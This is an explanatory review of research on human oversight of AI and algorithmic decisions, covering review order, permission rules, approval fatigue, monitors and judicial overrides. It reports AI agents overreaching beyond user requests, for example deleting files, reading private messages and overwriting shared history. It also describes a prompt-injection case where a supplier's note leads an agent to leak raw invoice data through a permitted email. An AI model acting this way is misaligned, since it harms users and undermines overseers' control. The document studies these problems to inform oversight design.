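Experiments that controlled the order found that reviewers did better when they read the case before seeing the AI's output, but took longer. In 2008 Taylor and colleagues had ten radiologists look for polyps in CT scans of the colon. The radiologists found the most polyps overall, especially small ones, when they searched before seeing the AI's marks (second reading). Having the marks visible from the start (concurrent reading) was faster and about as good for polyps of 6 mm or more. An independent search helped more here than it would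 in judging a lesion already in view, because polyps are easy to overlook in a large volume of images.

### Linear sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure after mistakes in which examiners' knowledge of a suspect influenced how they read the evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose prints a computer search had returned as a possible match. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had "found" features in the blurred Madrid print after seeing them in Mayfield's clear ones.

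Dror and colleagues set out linear sequential unmasking in 2015. In this procedure, an examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. It also limits how far the examiner can change that first analysis and requires a record of any changes.

Computer output can influence fingerprint examiners much as a suspect's print can. In a study published in 2012, Dror and colleagues inserted 3,680 computer-generated lists of candidate prints into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. Most support for sequential unmasking comes from experiments like this one, which show that examiners can be influenced. They do not compare error rates with and without the procedure, so its practical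 benefit is less certain than the problem it addresses.

In the forensic version, the examiner commits to a description of the evidence before reaching a verdict, which may also be useful for reviewers of AI. A radiologist could record "bright area near the left ventricle" but no diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. She would then have less to defend than if she had recorded a diagnosis, and she could not later persuade herself that she had already seen something the AI suggested. None of the trials above tested this.

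### When a first judgement is worth protecting

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's should help most when reviewers are at least about as accurate as the AI, or have information it lacks. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this rule could therefore be sensible for the very experienced radiologists, who were about as accurate as the AI, but harmful for the inexperienced ones. The rule will also suit fewer reviewers as AI improves, unless their mistakes remain very different from the AI's and they can recognise when they are right.

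A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on average may still be more accurate in some types of case. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people added useful information mainly when the AI was unsure. A department could require a first judgement only in such cases, which would also limit the extra work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos similarly suggest that designers reserve forcing functions for the small fraction of decisions where they are likely to improve the result.

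The procedure can be worthwhile even when it adds errors, because some errors do more harm than others. In the meal experiment, the forcing functions raised the share of right answers by roughly 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right. For an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, that trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might well be true of a missed brain haemorrhage, but perhaps not of a misjudged permit application.

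The first judgement must also be independent of the AI, and hiding the AI's output in the current case does not guarantee that. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simulated medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors when they later worked without it. Reviewers who have used the same system for years may enter the answer it is likely to give before they see its output.

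Commit-first review at least gives an organisation the records it needs to evaluate the procedure, because each file contains the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. When the correct answer later becomes known, the organisation can count how often the reviewer or the AI was right when they disagreed, and how often reviewers gave up a right answer or kept a wrong one. It could try the procedure on a random sample of cases for a few months, then extend it only to the reviewers and types of case for which first answers improved the final decision.

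## Trials of fixed review procedures and standing permission rules

Unlike commit-first review, standing permissions should reduce the reviewer's work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether these permissions also protect people from an agent that does more than they asked for.

### Rules that users write for an agent

In this preregistered experiment, 113 US adults who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the tasks the user had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls "overreach". These were phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, buying a $25 lounge pass and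 reading private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote standing permissions before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

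| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated review first (44 people) | Wrote rules in advance (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). All three groups let most required actions go ahead. They also felt similarly in control, so the people with the weakest protection did not notice it was weaker.

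The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreach actions between them, which their rules handled as follows.

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Blocked | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

About 90% of the overreach that went ahead did so because the user approved it on the spot. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four of their rules. An "ask" rule doesn't commit the user to a decision, so most participants had written a policy that left them deciding case by case.

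Some rule-writers also abandoned limits they had stated minutes earlier. Before the task, all participants answered questions about examples such as an assistant that reads private messages without being asked. In 56 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" to such an example, then chose "ask" as the rule, and later received a request for that kind of overreach. They approved 24 of these requests. Self-binding should help in this situation, although the rule-writers may have had good reasons for changing their minds once they saw the details.

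### Why the rule-writers approved more

Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach requests that reached them, compared with 40% for people asked to approve each action and 46% for those with automated review. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory because the groups saw different requests. Rule-writers who most disliked an action could forbid it in advance, which left the more permissive people to answer the requests.

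That cannot be the whole explanation, because rule-writers would still have approved a larger share than either of the other groups even if they had denied every action that their "allow" and "never" rules settled. Their 133 approvals amount to 54% of all 245 overreach actions, including those that never reached the user. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous, but the experiment did not test this. Groups of this size can also differ somewhat by chance.

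Overreach may also be harmless. All 31 rule-writers who received the request to phone the airport approved it, as did 88% of people asked to approve each action, and a traveller might well welcome the call. The pattern remains when that request is excluded, with approval rates of 61% for rule-writers, 32% for people asked to approve each action and 40% for those with automated review, though some people may simply have wanted the insurance.

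Recruitment is a more serious weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, which left 94 usable participants, only 16 of them rule-writers. Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone, so over half of the rule-writers were not randomly assigned. The late recruits did not create the result, because the gaps were slightly larger among the first 94, at 25 points compared with approving every action and 19 compared with automated review. However, 16 of 94 is surprisingly few if the software was set to create equal groups. More people may have given up when they had to write rules, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

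The finding about automated review is less secure. After correction for six comparisons, the difference between rule-writers and people who approved everything remained statistically significant, but the difference between rule-writers and automated review did not. Yan had also predicted that rules would save time overall and match people's earlier preferences better than automated review. The data supported neither prediction, though an 18-action session gives people little chance to recover the time they spend writing rules.

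The experiment also provides some evidence against fatigue as an explanation for over-trust in short sessions. For one group, automated review removed eight harmless requests, leaving ten, of which seven were overreach. This group still blocked no more of the overreach than people who answered all 18 requests. Reducing the number of requests might help more over a whole working day.

### What better rules could have done

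Participants could set rules only for four broad categories. Setting all four to "never" would have blocked all seven overreach actions (a 100% catch rate), but also six of the 11 required ones, including the airport ride (a 55% false-rejection rate). With categories this broad, "ask" was a reasonable choice for spending, sending and deleting.

Private information was different because both actions in that category were overreach. "Never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They could not know which actions would come up that day. Someone who had studied many such days could have known, and might have set that category to "never" for everybody. If people had then blocked the other five overreach actions as often as those asked to approve every action did, the catch rate would have been about 70% instead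 of 60%, with no additional false rejections.

That estimate assumes that prohibiting some actions doesn't make people more lenient about the rest, which is doubtful given how the rule-writers behaved. The experiment tested rules that beginners wrote once, in four categories, for an assistant that could not spend their real money, so it provides little evidence about rules that a security team or a hospital writes from experience. It also didn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules, since no group worked under the same rules written by someone else.

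### Rules that software enforces

Yan describes how Anthropic's Claude Code enforces "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for particular commands, folders or web addresses. It also has "hard denies", which block an action even if the user wants it, but the user can escape them by switching to a mode in which they don't apply. Having to switch may stop a programmer who approves requests out of habit, but is unlikely to stop one who has decided to finish the job that night. An employer who wants the rule to hold must therefore also control who can change mode.

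Software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program in which a language model sorted an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions, then simulated "never" rules on 120 tools, many of them deliberately hard to classify. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and stopped 4% of the other tools. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the share of forbidden tools missed to 11% but raised the share of other tools stopped to 7%. Yan assigned the categories by hand in the experiment with people, so rules in real use would probably miss more forbidden actions than the rules in that experiment did.

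A rule about single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent email an auditor, but only with summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a standing permission to email the auditor would let the file through.

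The proposed remedy is a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from and compares the proposed action with the user's original restriction. It can enforce that restriction as a binding rule by blocking any action that breaks it or that the monitor cannot assess. In simulated attacks on two small language models, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 110 of 240 runs without the block and 13 of 240 with it. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only slightly, from 214 to 206 out of 240. But when the monitor received an incomplete record of one agent's actions, it blocked whatever it could not assess, and that agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks.

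### Putting the evidence in front of the reviewer

Hossain and colleagues also tested what people need to see to judge such requests themselves. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
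| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

As the screens improved, reviewers became more suspicious of all requests, but they also got better at telling bad requests from good ones. Between the first screen and the last, d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. Most of the gain came from supplying the missing facts. The final step only rearranged those facts and may have had no effect, since its confidence interval ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Each screen was tested with 20 people, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis.

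Half of the requests were unsafe, probably a far higher share than in ordinary work. If all mistakes count equally, the last screen is better than the first only when more than about 16% of requests are unsafe. If 3% are unsafe, the last screen is better when a harmful approval is at least six times as bad as a needless refusal, a condition easily met when an agent can leak a company's accounts.

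These screens changed what reviewers saw, but no rule required them to read the evidence or record what they found. A list of criteria shown on screen can also go unused, as happened in an experiment on checking figures from company reports.

### When rejecting takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment with 2,784 people that the International AI Safety Report cites. Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but written by the researchers, and judged whether the figure was right. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

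That requirement led people to reject fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. The abstract mentions only the increase in accepted wrong figures, as does the abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop*, so both make the requirement look more harmful than it was. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

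The seven tables used to measure performance had four wrong suggestions and three right ones. With that mix, accuracy could stay the same only if the false-rejection rate fell about a third more than the catch rate. Suppose the catch rate fell by three points and the false-rejection rate by four. In an office where the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, reviewers would miss one or two more errors and make 38 fewer needless rejections. Making rejection harder could therefore reduce total errors where the AI is usually right, but it could still be a bad rule where a missed error can kill someone.

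Effort affected how participants behaved in the study by Beck and colleagues, as it did in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Higher pay also made a difference in the maze studies, but Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from a bonus for accuracy. Only the most accurate 10% received the £0.75 bonus, so many participants may have thought they had no chance of winning it. They may also have been trying their best already.

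Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. They were more accurate partly because the AI was wrong more than half the time in the tables that counted. An employer who chose sceptics to check a system that is right 95% of the time might end up with more errors. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

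Every screen also listed the conditions a correct figure had to meet, such as covering the whole company and being in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Participants caught 82% of figures with garbled digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counts. Displaying the list did not ensure that people applied it. Its benefit is unknown because no group worked without it. A checklist that requires a separate answer for each condition would demand more of participants and might tire them sooner.

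### Decision gates before the results are visible

A decision gate stops work until a person approves the next stage. If the gate comes before the results are visible, an attractive result cannot influence the decision. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested gates on AI agents that carried out social science studies from choosing a question to writing the paper.

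In 100 runs, a person had to approve the AI agents' research question and then their method for establishing cause and effect, before seeing the final estimates. The same person later decided whether to publish. In another 100 runs, the agents worked from start to finish without approval. Three experts, who did not know which version had produced each study, found critical failures in 16% of the runs with required approvals and 72% of those without.

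The version with gates also processed its data with fixed, repeatable code, while the other let the language model write its own code. A further 80 runs tested the two features separately.

| | Runs with a critical failure, with gates | Runs with a critical failure, without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the AI | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

There were three fewer failures with gates in one comparison and five fewer in the other. Even combined, these differences could be due to chance.

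The way the researchers counted failures also favoured the gates, because they recorded a success whenever the person refused to publish a flawed study. The experts found the method not credible in 35 of the 100 main runs with gates, but only 16 runs counted as failures, so the failure count left out at least 19 flawed designs. Without gates, the method was not credible in 69 runs. The difference between 69 and 35 still favours the gates, but it also reflects the fixed code. Stopping bad studies is a real benefit, but a person who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero, so a full assessment of the gates would also need to count the sound studies they stopped.

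The publication gate also came after the results, so it did not commit anyone to a decision in advance. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a study of health insurance in rural China compared two groups that were already diverging before the policy began, and the person rejected the study only at that last gate. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for giving someone the power to refuse publication than for making decisions before the results are visible.

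### Second reviewers and planted errors

A second reviewer may catch what the first one misses, but the effect on total errors depends on how the office combines their answers. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the licensing official catches 40% of its errors and wrongly rejects 3% of its correct decisions. An equally good colleague reviews the same files, and their mistakes are unrelated.

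| Rule | AI errors caught | Right decisions rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Reject if either reviewer objects | 32 | 56.1 | 74.1 |
| Reject only if both object | 8 | 0.9 | 42.9 |

Letting either person reject the AI's decision raises the share of its errors caught to 64%, but adds so many wrong rejections that total errors increase. This rule beats a single reviewer only if a wrong acceptance does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches follows this rule, because one doubtful verifier is enough to prevent action. Requiring both people to object leaves more of the AI's errors in place but almost eliminates wrong rejections.

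Real reviewers' mistakes are seldom unrelated. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an equation from research on software reliability to show what happens when an AI that writes code and an AI that checks it have the same weaknesses. The same reasoning applies to two people. If their chances of missing a given error are *m*₁ and *m*₂, then across all errors

share both miss = average *m*₁ × average *m*₂ + covariance of *m*₁ and *m*₂.

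The covariance is positive when both officials find the same errors hard to catch. Suppose each official misses 30% of obvious errors and 90% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each official misses 60% of errors overall, but 45% get past both, instead of the 36% expected if their misses were independent. Seeing the AI's answer first could increase this overlap, as it may have done for Skitka's pairs of students.

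Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently, with one group judging the AI's suggestions and another correcting those that the first group rejects. The first group would then have no typing to avoid by accepting a wrong suggestion. The second group could restore suggestions that the first had wrongly rejected, but it would never see the errors that the first had accepted. Beck and colleagues did not test this proposal in their experiment.

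In ordinary work, nobody knows how many real errors reviewers have missed, so planting errors is one way to measure the share they catch. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend inserting known bad outputs into the stream of approvals. They also recommend reviewing past cases with enough time to establish the right answers, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

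Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 61%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to between 31% and 50%. But if only one case in 100 is planted, a reviewer has to handle 10,000 cases to see 100 planted errors. Planting errors more often would speed up the measurement, but making errors more common could itself raise the catch rate, as it did in the visual-search experiments.

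Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the same reviewer misses. A reviewer who misses 60% of the AI's errors and 30% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2, and testing with planted errors alone would make the review look much safer than it is. To calculate the ratio, an organisation must still find some of the AI's own errors another way, such as through a slow audit of a random sample.

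### Limits on how much one person reviews

Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum load for each reviewer that varies with the risk of the cases. The organisation would track approvals per hour, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors caught. If the load went over the limit, the system would slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person authorise in advance a range of actions that an agent can quickly undo, such as temporarily blocking a suspicious internet address. The agent could take those actions without asking but would need approval for anything else.

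Neither of these works tested its proposal in a trial with reviewers. The case for a load limit rests on evidence that people get worse at reviewing as requests accumulate. To choose a limit, an organisation would have to measure how its own reviewers perform at several workloads. If they miss most errors even when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, reducing their workload will not be enough.

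## Records of approvals and overrides in deployed systems

Many organisations that use AI keep records of which AI decisions their reviewers approved and which they overrode. Unlike short experiments, these records show the habits people form over months of ordinary work, when a mistake can delete their own files or send someone to jail.

However, the records often don't include the right answer, sometimes because the decision prevents anyone from learning it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. Reviewers also don't receive cases at random, so a manager who often overrides an AI may do so because good applicants are scarce where he works.

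### What users of a coding agent approve

Users of the coding agent Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company treats these rates as a sign of approval fatigue.

The rates alone cannot show why refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have paid less attention, the agent may have made fewer doubtful requests, or the two figures may cover different users. Many users have also written rules that decide some requests automatically, which changes the mix of requests they still see.

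Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. This suggests that people can be critical of its output, but a plan also gives them more to object to than a request to run a routine test does. A programmer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another design. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is better evidence of inattention.

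Settings files show how users avoid approval requests altogether. Most of these settings concern the shell, a program that runs typed commands and can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
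| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks turned off | 25% |

Many of the rules permit far more than they seem to. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, but either way, between about a quarter and a half of active users had given the agent nearly unlimited permission. The share with a shell rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

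Most of the people who wrote rules in Yan's study, by contrast, chose "ask". But they supervised only 18 actions, while a programmer may face hundreds of requests in a day. Programmers who write rules to stop these interruptions will probably write broad ones. Standing permissions can therefore weaken protection even when the software enforces them perfectly.

Anthropic responded by making the software ignore users' broadest permission rules in "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether to allow an action. Narrow rules still apply, such as permission to run a tool that formats code. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

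Anthropic also tested the classifier on records of its own employees' work. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Employees had refused these 52 actions or someone had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

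In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may be worse for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Why the flagged sessions cannot settle which mode is safer

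In August Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

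These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions the software flagged in each mode. The difference could therefore arise even if both modes were equally dangerous, as in this invented example.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Sessions flagged in total | 159 | 417 |
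| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode looks safer here only because the software flagged more of its harmless sessions. That could happen if, for instance, the software flagged sessions for actions that the classifier had already blocked.

Users also chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Those who chose auto mode may instead have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, in which case the figures understate auto mode's advantage.

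In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for some subscription plans and left it optional for others, which makes a better comparison possible. Researchers with access to all sessions could measure how the rate of harm changed under each kind of plan. If it fell further where the default had changed, lasting differences between the two groups of users could not explain the larger drop.

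### What developers say they check

A log records that a user clicked "approve" but not what the user read first. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to learn more about how people supervise agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work, and rarely watched it while it worked. Some listed actions that it must never take, while others kept the default settings. The developers also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones, partly to make the results easier to check. This early oversight may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans, since changing a plan takes less work than changing finished code.

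Many of the developers took shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's finished code. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although both agents may make the same mistake.

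Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. But the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were errors of the kind that pass a test. A fixed procedure could address one shortcut by requiring the reviewer to compare the finished code with the plan.

One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. The interviews don't measure how common each habit is or how many errors it lets through. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and people who leave an agent to work for hours may need to watch it more closely.

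### Judges who depart from risk scores

Courts in the United States have longer records of overrides, although their risk scores come from simpler statistical models than today's AI. In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of non-violent felonies on their risk of reoffending. The sentencing guidelines recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores, but judges could decide otherwise.

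In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a lenient recommendation, who were nearly alike in other respects. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered.

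Nobody can observe whether a person in prison would have reoffended if free, so Stevenson and Doleac compared groups. They measured how sentences and reoffending changed among defendants eligible for the risk score, relative to ineligible defendants. Overall incarceration for non-violent offences stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended. The tool rated these defendants as high-risk because age strongly predicts crime. It raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so these overrides count as under-trust only if preventing reoffending is the sole aim of a sentence.

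In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. Making the score binding would therefore have meant deciding a moral question as well as a predictive one. But with judges free to depart from the score, racial disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence, partly because judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

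*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large US city where judges may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again. It compares the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Keeping the share the same prevents a lenient judge from looking unskilled merely because she releases more people.

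The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They could do so because judges received cases almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80% and sees misconduct in 12% of those released, while another releases 90% and sees it in 13%. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the whole group. The researchers repeated this estimate for many risk-score cut-offs.

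On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides no better than random. Other ways of extending the trend and other definitions of misconduct gave similar results, but every version depends on an assumption about people who were not released.

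A cap on overrides would not have separated the good judges from the weaker ones, because both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar years of experience, though fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. The good judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

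Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts missing from the algorithm, and constraining the least skilled judges if teaching fails. Giving more discretion to judges with a good record would need a lot of data. An organisation needs about 200 overrides with known outcomes to tell reliably whether 60% of a reviewer's overrides are right or only 50%, and it never learns what defendants kept in jail would have done if released.

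### Approval as protection from blame

Judges may follow an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, such as public scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual decisions.

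Recommendations can also make leniency safer for the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions of risk had not changed.

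Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing how much blame judges risk for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can cite that advice if the person commits a crime. A rule that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval could strengthen the incentive to follow the recommendation, because only overrides would record the reviewer's own reasoning. An organisation could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

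### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test when hiring for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant even when a green one was available.

Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions to the test's ranking hired workers who left sooner. Some green applicants whom managers had passed over got jobs at the same firms later, and they stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. This comparison gives some evidence of how passed-over applicants would have done, which is usually missing.

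Unlike the bail judges, managers with high override rates did worse. An unusually high rate could justify examining a manager's choices, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic penalty, because the study compared averages and some individual overrides may have been right. Managers may also override more often at workplaces where few people want to stay, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove this difference.

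### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment with planted errors. Screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a software tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labeled some high-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations. A screener needs a supervisor's approval to close such a case.

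The fault made some of the tool's inputs wrong, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases the tool had labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake.

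Reviewers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have been marked for mandatory investigation had about the same chance of being investigated even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Reviewers who followed only the score would have missed many of these cases.

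When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the investigations led the county to provide services, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. This suggests that the screeners had good reason to investigate the families whose displayed scores were too low. The outcome is known only for families the county investigated, so these figures cannot show how many children at risk were in the families it did not investigate.

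In this study, an error means that the score shown to screeners differed from the recalculated score, which may itself be wrong about a child. The screeners may not have noticed any errors, because someone who relied mainly on the phone call and the family's records would also investigate more of the cases with higher true risk.

It probably helped that the screeners could consult the original records, which were often right where the tool's inputs were wrong, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well. The fault also involved facts a person could look up, and screeners might be much worse at spotting a poor prediction based on correct data.

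This evidence favours limiting the grounds for overrides rather than their number. For example, a rule could let a reviewer override a score only after identifying a fact that the tool got wrong or left out. The county had a looser rule that required a supervisor's approval, and screeners still closed about a third of the "mandatory" cases. The study had no comparison group without that requirement, so it cannot show whether supervisors blocked the worst overrides.

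### Doctors' notes after a chatbot's report

Specialists in a large clinical trial also seem to have kept their independence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 2,069 patients saw 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which sent the specialist a report with the patient's medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot by themselves and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it.

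The researchers checked whether the specialists were copying the chatbot by testing if an automatic classifier could distinguish notes written after a chatbot report from notes written without one. The classifier did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

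The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but the chatbot could influence doctors without changing their notes much. If it usually suggests what a doctor would have decided anyway, the two sets of notes will look alike even if some doctors stop thinking for themselves. A few harmful changes among many ordinary cases would also be hard to detect by comparing the notes.

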